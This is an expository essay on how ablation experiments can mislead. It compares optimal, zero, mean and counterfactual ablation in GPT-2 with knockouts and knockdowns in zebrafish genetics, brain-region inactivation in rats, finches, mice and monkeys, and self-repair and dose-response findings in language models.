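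No total ablation can produce a smaller loss gap than a*, and the proof is short. Let A be the replacement value used by any total ablation. A may be a constant, as in zero and mean ablation, or it may be random, as in resampling. Suppose A happens to equal a. Since A is independent of the input, this reveals nothing about which input the model is processing, and the expected loss is g(a). Averaging over the possible values of A gives

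loss gap = E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

because an average of numbers that are all at least g(a*) can't be less than g(a*). The argument fails for counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the input. Each replacement value then occurs only with certain inputs, and it may suit those inputs better than any single constant would. In the extreme case, a researcher could "replace" every activation with itself, and the loss would be zero.

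There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean and repeatedly adjusting the value in whatever direction reduces the loss. For attention heads, they restrict the search to outputs the head's own weights could produce, because an unrestricted constant might write to parts of the residual stream that the head can't reach.

### The results for GPT-2 Small

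Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. The second column below gives the average loss gap over all 156 components. The third gives the median, across components, of the optimal gap divided by the other method's gap. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches that of counterfactual ablation, where 1 means an identical order. "Counterfactual mean" replaces an activation with its average over the partner prompts.

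| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

At the median component, another constant removed just as much information as zero did but caused only 11 percent as much damage, so about 89 percent of the damage from zeroing was avoidable. For mean ablation, the avoidable share was 67 percent. This makes it hard to read a zero or mean ablation score as a measure of how much the model needed the component's information.

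The agreement with counterfactual ablation is harder to assess. Li and Janson count the correlation of 0.907 in favour of their method, optimal ablation, because they regard counterfactual ablation as probably the best earlier measure of deletion, at least when researchers can build good pairs. But they also argue that optimal ablation is more accurate. If so, perfect agreement wouldn't be desirable, and the correlation can't show which method is better.

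The optimal and counterfactual gaps are nearly equal at the median component, but averaged over all components, the counterfactual gap is more than eight times as large as the optimal gap. A minority of components must account for most of that difference. They may be the ones that carry names, since a partner prompt gives them a specific wrong name, while a constant can avoid favoring any one name.

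### Circuits and stored facts

Li and Janson then used optimal ablation to look for circuits. They divided GPT-2 Small into 32,491 connections between components and searched for small subsets that could reproduce the model's predictions while the other connections were ablated. On the indirect-object task, circuits of 1,000 connections had a loss 32 percent lower with optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation, 62 percent lower than with mean ablation and 88 percent lower than with resampling.

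Li and Janson also checked a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under the other ablation methods, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 percent less loss than the handmade one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size improved on it by only 29 percent. They suggest that spoofing from the excluded components had made a good handmade circuit look bad.

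That is plausible, but tuning may explain some of the improvement. The search adjusts the constants and the choice of connections together. One constant vector for each component gives it up to about 19,000 numbers to adjust. These numbers cannot vary with the input, but together they can encode what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word is always a name. Li and Janson decided against a separate constant for each connection, partly because the extra freedom might increase what the model can compute.

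The method also changed the results of causal tracing, a technique for finding where a model stores facts. The researcher corrupts the words that name the subject in a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores one part of the model to its original activation. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that part probably carries the fact. The original version corrupts the subject with random noise. Li and Janson used an optimal constant instead and compared the two versions on GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family.

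The intact model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6 percent. Noise reduced this to 12.3 percent and the constant to 8.7 percent. Restoring five adjacent attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20.2 percent of the intact model's advantage with noise, while restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 percent with the constant. Groups of layers centred between 15 and 23 recovered an average of 7.0 percent with noise but only 1.7 percent with the constant. Optimal ablation therefore attributes more of the recovery to a few layers and very little to most of the others. There is no independent record of where GPT-2 XL stores its facts, so this result isn't necessarily more accurate.

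### What the best constant can conceal

Like mean ablation, optimal ablation can't show whether a model needs a component's constant contribution. If the component's output never varies over the reference distribution, that output is the best constant, so the loss gap is zero.

The method doesn't remove all spoofing either, as Li and Janson acknowledge. Suppose a component writes s, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the next unit outputs +1 if it receives a positive number and −1 otherwise. Replacing s with any constant fixes the output at +1 or −1, which is wrong half the time and gives a mean squared error of 2. A model that could express uncertainty would output 0 and have an error of 1. Half of the optimal loss gap is therefore still spoofing, because the next unit has no neutral input.

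A more serious worry is that a* is chosen only to give a low loss, so it may be a value the component never outputs. Suppose the model contains a backup computation that derives s from another source but switches on only when the component's output is above 10. The component normally outputs +1 or −1, so the backup never runs. Mean ablation sets the component's output to 0, the model outputs 0, and the error is 1, which is exactly the error caused by losing s. But a constant of 11 would switch on the backup and reduce the error to zero. That makes 11 an optimal constant, and the component appears to contribute nothing.

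Li and Janson could reply that this is the correct answer to their question, because the model could have done the task without the component. But it would mislead a researcher who wants to know what the component does in a normal run. The example also challenges their claim that any loss above the optimal gap is due entirely to spoofing. Here the mean inserts no false information, and its gap is larger than the optimal constant's only because it fails to activate a hidden pathway.

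In practice, gradient descent might never reach 11. If it started at the mean of 0, small changes would only increase the loss, and it would stay there. An imperfect search may therefore keep researchers from ending up with some of the stranger optimal constants. However, the measured gap also depends on the starting point and the search settings, and the true minimum may be lower than the reported one.

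The component-by-component comparison dates from 2024 and covers one artificial task on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, so its exact percentages may not apply to larger models or ordinary text. Li and Janson expect the method to be most useful on irregular text, such as the maths solutions in *Thinking Sparks!*, because researchers can use the same constant at every position and don't need matched prompts.

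## The case for brief, partial and reversible disruption in biology

An animal born without a gene has had its whole development to adjust to the loss. Its cells may have increased the activity of similar genes, and its organs have grown without the missing protein. Some biologists therefore regard a knockout as a different, adapted system. Comparing it with normal animals shows how well the body manages after adjusting, but may reveal little about what the gene does when it is present. These biologists prefer fast, partial or reversible interventions because they give the animal less time or less need to adapt.

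For the fruit-fly gene pkm, the healthy mutants were probably a better guide to the gene's function than the knockdown, which had off-target effects. The case against knockouts depends on genes whose function is apparent after a knockdown but not in the mutant, such as the well-studied zebrafish gene egfl7.

### Healthy mutants and damaged knockdowns

The cells that line blood vessels secrete the protein Egfl7. Knocking down its gene in zebrafish, frogs or human cells stops vessels from forming proper tubes, but mice without the gene show no obvious defects. To find out why, Rossi and colleagues made a zebrafish mutant by deleting four base pairs of egfl7. The deletion changes how the rest of the gene is read, so the cell can make at most a fragment of 77 amino acids instead of the normal 277. Fewer than 5 percent of the mutants had a brain bleed three days after fertilisation. The mutants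 otherwise had normal-looking vessels and grew into fertile adults.

Embryos injected with a morpholino against egfl7 had severe vessel defects. The team used a dose of 1 nanogram, which reduced the amount of protein by about 80 percent without switching on p53, a stress-response gene that morpholinos often activate as a side effect. They chose it because doses of 2 or 4 nanograms did switch on p53.

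They then crossed fish that each carried one broken copy of egfl7 and performed the knockdown in the offspring. On average, a quarter of these offspring have two normal copies, half are carriers with one, and a quarter are mutants with none. If the morpholino did its damage through some other gene, the damaged embryos should show the same proportions, or about 8 normal, 16 carriers and 8 mutants out of 32. The team found 17 normal, 12 carriers and 3 mutants. At half the dose, one of 42 damaged embryos was a mutant, as were eight of ten embryos that looked healthy.

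Most of the damage therefore came from the loss of Egfl7, the opposite of the result for pkm in flies. A few mutants were damaged at 1 nanogram, which suggests that a little of the effect was still off-target at that dose.

A mutant may resist the morpholino only because it has no working gene left to suppress. That explanation doesn't apply to carriers, which still have one working copy. Carriers should outnumber normal embryos two to one, but they didn't among the damaged embryos, so something was protecting them.

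Rossi and colleagues measured more than 6,000 proteins in day-old embryos. Only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly between mutants and normal fish. It was more than five times as abundant in the mutants, and it shares a functional region with Egfl7. The RNA for Emilin3a and two related proteins also rose in the mutants, but not in the knocked-down embryos. Carriers also had higher emilin activity. When the team injected emilin RNA together with the morpholino, circulation recovered in a significant share of the embryos. RNA from the mutant egfl7 gene had no such effect.

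This rescue shows that extra Emilin can stand in for Egfl7. To show that a mutant depends on its substitute, researchers have to take the substitute away. *Genotype to Phenotype* (Salanga and Salanga, 2021) reviews such an experiment on bag3, a gene whose knockdown damages the heart and muscles of zebrafish. Mutants without bag3 have normal hearts and muscles, and raised activity of a related gene, bag2. Knocking down bag2 in these mutants brought the damage back, which shows that they depend on bag2 as long as the second knockdown had no off-target effects of its own.

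### Faulty RNA as the trigger

A cell could compensate because it lacks a protein or because of something about the mutation itself. The results of Rossi and colleagues already suggested that the mutation was responsible. They blocked the protein Vegfaa, which also acts in blood vessels, by giving embryos a defective version that interferes with the normal one. A related gene, vegfab, became more active in vegfaa mutants but not in these embryos. In another fish line, a three-base deletion removed one unimportant amino acid from Egfl7, and the emilin genes stayed at their usual level of activity, so damage to the DNA was not enough by itself to trigger compensation.

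In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (2019), El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues proposed that the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA triggers compensation. Many mutations introduce a stop signal too early in the message. Cells detect such messages and break them down, a process called nonsense-mediated decay. On this account, the decay increases the activity of genes whose sequences resemble that of the mutated gene.

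Salanga and Salanga describe the group's tests on six zebrafish genes, including egfl7 and vegfaa. In each mutant, at least one related gene had become more active. Supplying the normal RNA, from which the embryo could make the missing protein, did not change this response. For three of the genes, the group then deleted either the whole gene or its promoter, the stretch of DNA where the cell starts copying the gene into RNA. These mutants produced no faulty RNA, and the related genes stayed at their normal level of activity. Disabling upf1, a gene that cells need to break down faulty RNA, reduced that breakdown and also prevented the compensation.

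If compensation hides the function of egfl7, mutants that cannot make the faulty RNA should have defects. El Brolosy reports in *Nature favours Nonsense* that fish with an egfl7 mutation that produces no faulty RNA did not compensate and had strong blood vessel defects. For this gene, the knockdown had shown the function better than the first mutant had.

*Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports similar evidence from a roundworm. Three mutants with early stop signals in unc-89, a very large gene related to the muscle protein titin, look normal and have raised activity of a related gene, sax-3. A fourth mutant has a deletion of 16,000 base pairs that removes part of the promoter and the first several exons (the segments of a gene that end up in the message). These worms grow poorly, and their offspring are sterile or fail to develop a normal line. This comparison is harder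 to interpret than the one in egfl7, because such a large deletion may also remove versions of the protein that the early stop signals leave intact.

How the decay of one gene's mRNA affects other genes is less certain. A doctoral thesis, *A novel role for mutant mRNA degradation in triggering transcriptional adaptation*, found that in mutants with decaying mRNA, a significant proportion of the genes that resemble the mutated one were more active. It suggests that fragments of the decaying mRNA reach these genes by matching their sequence, and it also implicates changes in how tightly the cell packs its DNA.

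Salanga and Salanga review a second study from 2019, which reached a similar conclusion by studying the gene capn3a. Knocking down this gene gives zebrafish small livers, but fish that inherit a mutation with an early stop signal have normal livers. Ten related genes were more active in the mutants. Two of them, capn8 and capn12, carried more of a chemical mark that accompanies active genes. The mark depended on Upf3a, a protein involved in RNA decay, and knocking down one of its partners made the mutants' livers small. The researchers used morpholinos to suppress both proteins, so part of the evidence for the mechanism comes from the method whose reliability is in dispute. *Nature* issued an author correction to the study in 2026.

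Even a well-supported mechanism doesn't explain every healthy mutant. Zebrafish without a working chsy1 gene, which helps build sugar chains in cartilage and other tissues, live and breed normally, although earlier knockdowns of the gene had caused severe defects in embryos. *Chondroitin/dermatan sulfate glycosyltransferase genes are essential for craniofacial development* compared the activity of five related genes in mutant and normal larvae and found no increase. Off-target effects of the knockdowns may explain the difference, or genes that were not measured may compensate for the loss.

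Defenders of null alleles can also use knowledge of this mechanism to improve their method. Deleting the gene's promoter removes the protein completely and also keeps the faulty RNA from being made, which protects against this form of compensation. But the animal still develops without the protein, which can cause compensation by another route.

### Compensation through lost feedback

The protein RPL22 is part of the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. It also limits the activity of a closely related gene, Rpl22l1. In mice without Rpl22, Rpl22l1 therefore becomes more active, and protein production continues normally. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017) suggest in *Genetic compensation* that the loss of this kind of feedback may be the first explanation to test when a mutant looks healthy.

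A knockdown can help with that test. If a shortage of protein causes the compensation, reducing the protein in any way should produce it. This seems to be true of the enzymes HDAC-1 and HDAC-2. Knocking out or knocking down either one raises the level of the other in several kinds of human and mouse cells. But mice with a mutant gene for the muscle protein dystrophin make more of a related protein, utrophin, which keeps their muscle disease mild, while mice with a dystrophin knockdown do not make more utrophin.

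Researchers can also put the missing protein back. In mouse cells with a mutant β-actin gene, the related γ-actin gene is more active than normal. Restoring β-actin did not reduce this activity, so a shortage of β-actin was not sustaining the increase.

A knockdown avoids compensation triggered by faulty RNA, but not compensation triggered by the loss of a protein's feedback, which begins as soon as the protein runs low. A researcher's main protection against the second kind is to disrupt the protein and measure the effects quickly.

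### Removing less, or removing it later

Compensation can take days to become visible. According to Salanga and Salanga, zebrafish with a mutation in nid1a have short bodies from the first to the third day after fertilisation. The defect gradually disappears by the fifth day, but embryos with a knockdown of the gene stay short. A researcher who examined the mutants only on day five would conclude that the gene doesn't affect body length.

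A conditional knockout delays the loss of a gene or confines it to one tissue. Researchers place short DNA sequences on either side of an essential part of the gene, and an enzyme later cuts out everything between them. They can make the enzyme work only in the liver, for example, or only after the animal gets a drug. The animal can then develop with the gene intact.

El-Brolosy and Stainier list several genes for which the result depends on where or when the gene is deleted. Mice that lack Sirt1 throughout the body have no obvious liver problems, but mice that lack it only in their liver cells develop fatty livers. Rb1 restrains cell division, and deleting it in resting mouse cells allows them to start dividing again. But cells from animals that never had the gene stay at rest, at least partly because they have more of a related protein, p107.

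This evidence fits the idea that animals adapt during development, but it has other possible explanations. In the whole-body Sirt1 mutant, every other organ also lacks the gene, and a change elsewhere may protect the liver. A late deletion also doesn't rule out compensation. If it leaves a damaged gene that still produces faulty RNA, the same response could begin in the adult. Rossi and colleagues saw the emilin genes become more active even in the embryos they had injected with gene-editing enzymes, so the response doesn't require an inherited mutation. Protein made before the deletion also remains until the cell breaks it down, so the protein is lost more gradually than the gene.

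Targeted protein degradation removes a protein directly. In a common version, researchers edit the gene so that its protein carries a small tag, then add a molecule that connects the tag to the cell's system for disposing of proteins. Much of the protein can disappear within hours, and it returns after they remove the molecule. The gene and its RNA stay intact, so there should be no faulty RNA to trigger compensation, and feedback has little time to act. But the tag can impair the protein before the experiment starts, and the small amount of protein that remains may be enough to meet the cell's needs. The speed is also a problem, because other processes that relied on a steady supply of the protein lose it all at once.

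Partial repression reduces a gene's output without changing its DNA. One method, CRISPR interference, uses a disabled form of the gene-editing enzyme Cas9 that attaches to the gene without cutting it and obstructs its copying into RNA. Rossi and colleagues used it on egfl7 as a second kind of knockdown. Aiming the enzyme at one strand of the DNA lowered the gene's RNA by about 60 percent and caused vessel defects like those from the morpholino. Aiming it at the other strand, where it does not block copying, caused no defects. Expression of the emilin genes did not change in either case. Since a morpholino and a disabled Cas9 are unlikely to disturb the same unintended genes, the similar defects are good evidence that the cause was the loss of egfl7 output.

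A partial reduction is easier to interpret when it causes a defect. A defect after a 60 percent reduction shows that the embryo needs more than the remaining 40 percent. If the embryos had been healthy, that result would have been as hard to interpret as it is after any other knockdown.

### Sudden silence in the brain

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed that briefly inactivating a brain region can be a worse guide to what the region normally does than lesioning it. Many researchers had thought brief inactivation was the better guide because it gives an animal no chance to recover by practising the task in a new way, as an animal with a lesion may do.

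Researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. The same laboratory had earlier found that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex, the region of the brain's outer layer most closely associated with movement. But when the researchers used muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural firing, to silence a small part of the motor cortex in five trained rats, performance collapsed. Optogenetic stimulation of the region also disrupted the skill, even in 50-millisecond bursts too weak to move a resting animal.

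The laboratory discovered the discrepancy by accident. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, it damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the region completely. Ten days later, without practice, the rat pressed the lever as well as before. The drug can't have had a stronger effect simply by reaching more tissue, because Otchy and colleagues estimate that it directly silenced a far smaller volume than the lesions destroyed.

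They suspected that the sudden silence had disturbed other regions that receive signals from the motor cortex. The circuits behind the rats' skill were unknown, so they tested the idea in zebra finches, whose song circuits are well mapped. A region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Five birds began singing again two days after Nif was lesioned on both sides of the brain, and their songs were much the same as before. Five other birds, given muscimol in Nif, produced variable, unstructured sounds like those of young birds starting to learn, or of adults that have lost HVC. Injections just above Nif, which were closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

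To watch the recovery, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. The current destroyed more than 80 percent of Nif on that side in only four of the 11 birds, and the main analysis uses those four. HVC's resting activity fell sharply, then recovered over several hours. The birds resumed singing after a little more than an hour on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third. Across all 11 birds, those that lost more of Nif had larger disturbances in HVC, which suggests that the lost input, not the electric current, caused the disturbance.

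Practice probably doesn't explain the recovery. After the lesions on both sides, the birds did not sing until the song had returned, and in the recorded birds HVC's activity pattern recovered mostly overnight. Otchy and colleagues favour homeostasis, the tendency of neurons to adjust their own sensitivity until they fire at their usual rate. In their computer model of HVC, neurons pass activity along a chain. Without input from Nif, many neurons did not reach the level at which they fire, so the simulated song slowed down and often stopped early. It recovered once the neurons became more sensitive. The real birds' songs also slowed down and stopped early before recovering, which supports the explanation, though other mechanisms could produce the same course.

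Otchy and colleagues call a region instructive if it supplies information or computation that the animal can't get elsewhere. A permissive region supplies nothing essential to the behaviour, but other regions fail if its activity suddenly stops. Nif seems to be permissive for an adult finch's song. It resembles the constant 100 in the toy model, which carries no information about the input, although the reader gives wrong answers without it. Unlike the reader, HVC can adjust to the loss.

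### How far the silence spreads

A brief inactivation also affects the tissue around its target. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, measured this in awake mice with eight optogenetic methods. Some suppress the main excitatory neurons directly, while others use light to activate inhibitory neurons, which then suppress the excitatory ones.

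Blue light fell to half its intensity 135 micrometres to the side of the beam's centre, but the silencing spread much further. With most of the methods, when activity at the centre had fallen by 90 percent, the suppression was still half as strong more than a millimetre away. This distance fell to 0.8 millimetres with the most sensitive direct method, and to about 0.5 millimetres when the light-sensitive protein was confined to a small patch of inhibitory neurons. A mouse's brain is about 10 millimetres long, so silencing one small area can easily reduce activity in neighbouring areas.

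Neurons in the cortex rely on each other for input, so when those at the centre stop firing, their neighbours receive less excitation and fire less too. Suppression two millimetres away lagged behind the centre by about 10 milliseconds, which fits this explanation.

The disturbance also outlasts the light. After half a second of moderate silencing, neurons fired about 10 percent more than normal once the light went off. After four seconds, the excess was more than 30 percent even at low power, and it took hundreds of milliseconds to fade. If an animal has to respond just after the light goes off, its brain is in a second unusual state, with too much activity.

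In monkeys, silencing neurons has varied effects on the surrounding tissue and doesn't simply make it quieter. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021) used light to silence excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, in two monkeys trained to detect striped patterns of varying contrast. They recorded from 214 units (single neurons or small groups) about 300 micrometres from the light, and every unit changed its firing in at least one condition.

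| Response about 300 micrometres from the light | Share of units |
|---|---|
| Suppressed at all contrasts | 42.5% |
| Increased at low contrast, suppressed at high contrast | 28.5% |
| Suppressed at low contrast, increased at high contrast | 20.1% |
| Increased at all contrasts | 8.9% |

More than half of these units therefore became more active under at least some conditions while the researchers were inactivating the area next to them. Stray light is an unlikely cause, because the suppressed units took about 93 milliseconds to respond, compared with 31 at the light source, and nothing changed when the screen was blank. The shares describe only units that the light affected, so they don't show what fraction of all neighbouring units changed.

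The mouse results look more uniform, but the experiments differ in the strength of suppression as well as the species. Li and colleagues could remove over 80 percent of the activity at the centre, whereas the light reduced firing in the monkeys by only about a quarter. Weakly suppressing one part of a network may leave its neighbours enough activity to respond in different ways.

The monkeys' performance became consistently worse only when activity fell in the surrounding tissue as well as where the light shone. When the surrounding responses were mixed, the changes in performance were mixed too. Andrei and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why optogenetic studies in monkeys have produced such varied results.

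### Testing too early or too late

A researcher who tests an animal immediately after disrupting a brain region may mistake the effects of disturbed neighbouring regions for the effects of losing the target. Waiting for those regions to recover also gives other parts of the brain time to take over the target's function, so a later test may understate its role. A two-day-old lesion and a two-second inactivation put the brain in different states, and neither is simply the natural state with one part missing.

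Waiting to test an animal after a lesion can conceal what the damaged structure does. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques for researchers who study people, describes two structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements, one at the front of the cortex and the other in the midbrain. It reports that a monkey with permanent damage to either structure has only temporary trouble making these movements, but the trouble persists if it loses both. Someone who tested the monkey only after it recovered from a single lesion would wrongly conclude that the damaged structure plays no part in moving the eyes.

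There is also no standard length of time to wait. The finches that lost Nif recovered their songs within two days. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a song circuit, and those finches sang abnormally for about two months. Their songs eventually recovered even though activity in the circuit had returned only partly to normal, so normal behaviour does not prove that the brain has returned to its usual state.

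Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, tried to separate the two errors by combining brief and long silencing in the same animals. They trained 13 mice to detect faint patterns. When they silenced V1 on a third of the trials, the mice did much worse on those trials. They then silenced V1 throughout sessions of about an hour, over six days. By the first full day, the mice had recovered most of their ability. When they went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials, the deficit returned, and by the fourth session it was as large as at the beginning.

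Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive and that other regions can take over when it is unavailable for long enough. If V1 had merely been permissive, the regions that depend on it should have adjusted during the long sessions and then resisted the brief silencing. These regions do not seem to have adjusted and then lost the adjustment overnight, while V1 was active again. If they had, the mice should have started each long session badly and improved as it went on, but the researchers found no such pattern.

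Their silencing was incomplete, as sustained light reduced V1's recorded activity by about 76 percent on average. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, point out that other regions may treat leftover activity as valid input even when it carries no information about the stimulus. This would be the brain's version of spoofing. Another possible explanation is that the mice learned to use a weak but steady signal from V1 when the light was always on, and could not do so when it came on unpredictably. In that case V1 would still be instructive, but no other region would have had to replace it.

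Lesions in the same study count against this explanation. Seven mice with V1 destroyed also regained much of their ability within about a week, with no V1 signal left to use. However, their recovery was incomplete, and they had lost many neurons in the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals to V1. The lasting deficit could have come from the missing cortex or from this secondary damage.

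## Whether a network compensates for a missing component

An animal that keeps an ability after losing a gene or a brain region may have adapted to the loss. A network can also keep a behaviour after an ablation, although its weights don't change. The component may have been unimportant, or later components may have compensated for its loss, an effect called self-repair. The replacement value itself may also have changed the later components' outputs, in which case the apparent repair is an artefact of the experiment.

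### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first encountered the problem when they studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced the model's performance on this task to a circuit that includes three name mover heads. These heads help the model output the right name by raising its logit, the score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. When the team ablated all three heads, the gap between the logits of the two names in the prompt shrank by only 5 percent.

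Some other heads now raised the right name's logit more than before, and the team called these backup name movers. The negative name movers, which normally lower that logit, now lowered it less, and one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), even raised it. The team could not explain why or how this happened.

McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the predicted token while everything else stays the same. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let everything downstream recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated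 attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. They called this the Hydra effect.

The earlier team had suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so might teach it to work around missing ones. But the 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favor networks that can compensate, though they present this as conjecture.

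The 70 percent combines two effects. After the ablation, some later attention layers contributed more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering "erasure", and when they ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from reduced erasure.

Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. No other component has taken over the lost function, and 0.3 accurately measures the first component's net effect. If a backup component had instead supplied 0.7 after the ablation, the logit would also have fallen by 0.3, but the first component would have contributed the full 1 in the normal run, so the ablation would have understated its contribution.

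### Noise and normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in models processing ordinary text. They resampled one attention head at a time in several model families and compared the drop in the correct token's logit with the direct effect lost. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

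Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda thought a single clear mechanism was unlikely to explain all this.

They found some self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or MLP layer could respond. Only normalisation could compensate. Before the model computes the logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' contributions to the logits grow. If those components add 10 to a logit and the divisor falls by 2 percent, they now add about 10.2.

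The size of this effect depends on the baseline. Rushing and Nanda examined the 2 percent of tokens where one head in a small Pythia model had its largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zeroing another head could raise the correct token's logit even when that head had been raising it.

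They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values at 0 and 100 percent. They first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but the normalisation result made them suspect that many cases are side effects of pushing a model off-distribution.

### Ablations as doses

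Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which resembles erasure. In their view, the later component already counteracts the ablated one in the normal run, and the ablation removes that opposition. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states of the model, and a component that was already responding to the signal can look the same as one that switched on when the signal disappeared. The team therefore varied the strength of the signal.

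They used pairs of inputs that call for opposite answers. Suppose a component has activation a on one input and a′ on its partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with any value v then gives the component a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 moves it to the midpoint, where it no longer indicates which of the two inputs the model received. A dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, which inverts the signal.

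The toy component that writes 100 + s shows where the usual baselines fall on this scale. Its activation is 101 on one input and 99 on the partner, so replacing it with the mean of 100 gives a dose of 0. Resampling gives a dose of +1 or −1 at random. Zeroing gives a dose of −100 when s = +1 and +100 when s = −1, so it makes the signal a hundred times as strong on every input and also inverts it on half of them.

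Mean ablation is neutral here only because every pair has the same midpoint. If the activations on some pair were 100.6 and 100.4, the midpoint would be 100.5, and replacing an activation with the mean of 100 would be a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 under mean ablation. A researcher who uses zero, mean or resample ablation therefore doesn't control the dose, which differs from one input to the next.

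The team then measured how much a later component contributes to the right answer at each dose. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner input, with the earlier component at the corresponding dose there, and recorded how far the right answer's lead fell. A positive contribution E means that the later component supports the right answer, and a negative one means that it opposes it. They propose that

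E(λ) = own + γλ

where own is the contribution at dose 0 and γ is the strength of the later component's dependence on the earlier one. If γ is negative, they call the later component a counterweight. If it is positive, the component is a relay, which passes the signal on.

A counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1 contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in the normal run, so it works against the right answer. Once the signal is gone, it contributes +0.5. Its weights and the rule by which it responds to its input are the same in both runs, but a researcher who saw only these two runs might conclude that the component had changed to compensate for the loss. A dormant backup's contribution would be about 0 in the normal run, stay there as the signal weakened, and rise only after the signal fell below some level.

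### Results in four models

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half the total effect on the verdict. The team varied the dose in these neurons, which they call the core.

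For the later components, they searched the models' weights for neurons and parts of attention heads that promote or suppress words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong". The core could influence 81 of these components. For 68 of them, γ differed reliably from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This count shows how many components depend on the core, but the test behind it doesn't check whether the dependence is linear.

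To check the shape of the response, the team fitted lines to measurements at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65 percent of the variance at the new doses in Mistral, 80 percent in Gemma, and 90 to 91 percent in Qwen and Llama. Joining the neighbouring measurements gave better predictions, so the true responses are slightly curved. The results are evidence against a sudden switch in most of these components, but they don't show that the response is a straight line rather than another smooth shape.

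The table gives the contribution, in logits, of one featured counterweight in each model. The values come from the fitted lines and are averaged over true and false statements.

| Model | Normal run (λ = +1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Signal inverted (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma | −0.94 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Qwen | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

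When the signal is gone, all four neurons still push against the right answer, but less strongly, which makes the loss of the core look smaller than the core's direct effect. None of them replaces the core's function at that dose. The worked example, where the contribution turns positive at dose 0, is therefore more extreme than the team's featured cases.

In the three models where the team checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in the featured neurons. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's findings, because deleting a head's normal output, as they did, tends to shrink the residual stream, while moving a neuron towards its partner's value doesn't necessarily shrink it.

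Responses level off outside doses of −1 to +1, and the team doesn't claim that the law holds there. Zero ablation can easily fall outside this range, as it does in the toy model, so the law may not describe the ablations it is meant to explain. The task is also narrow, with a single word as the answer. The team selected components by their readable labels, so the sample would have excluded any dormant backup without such a label.

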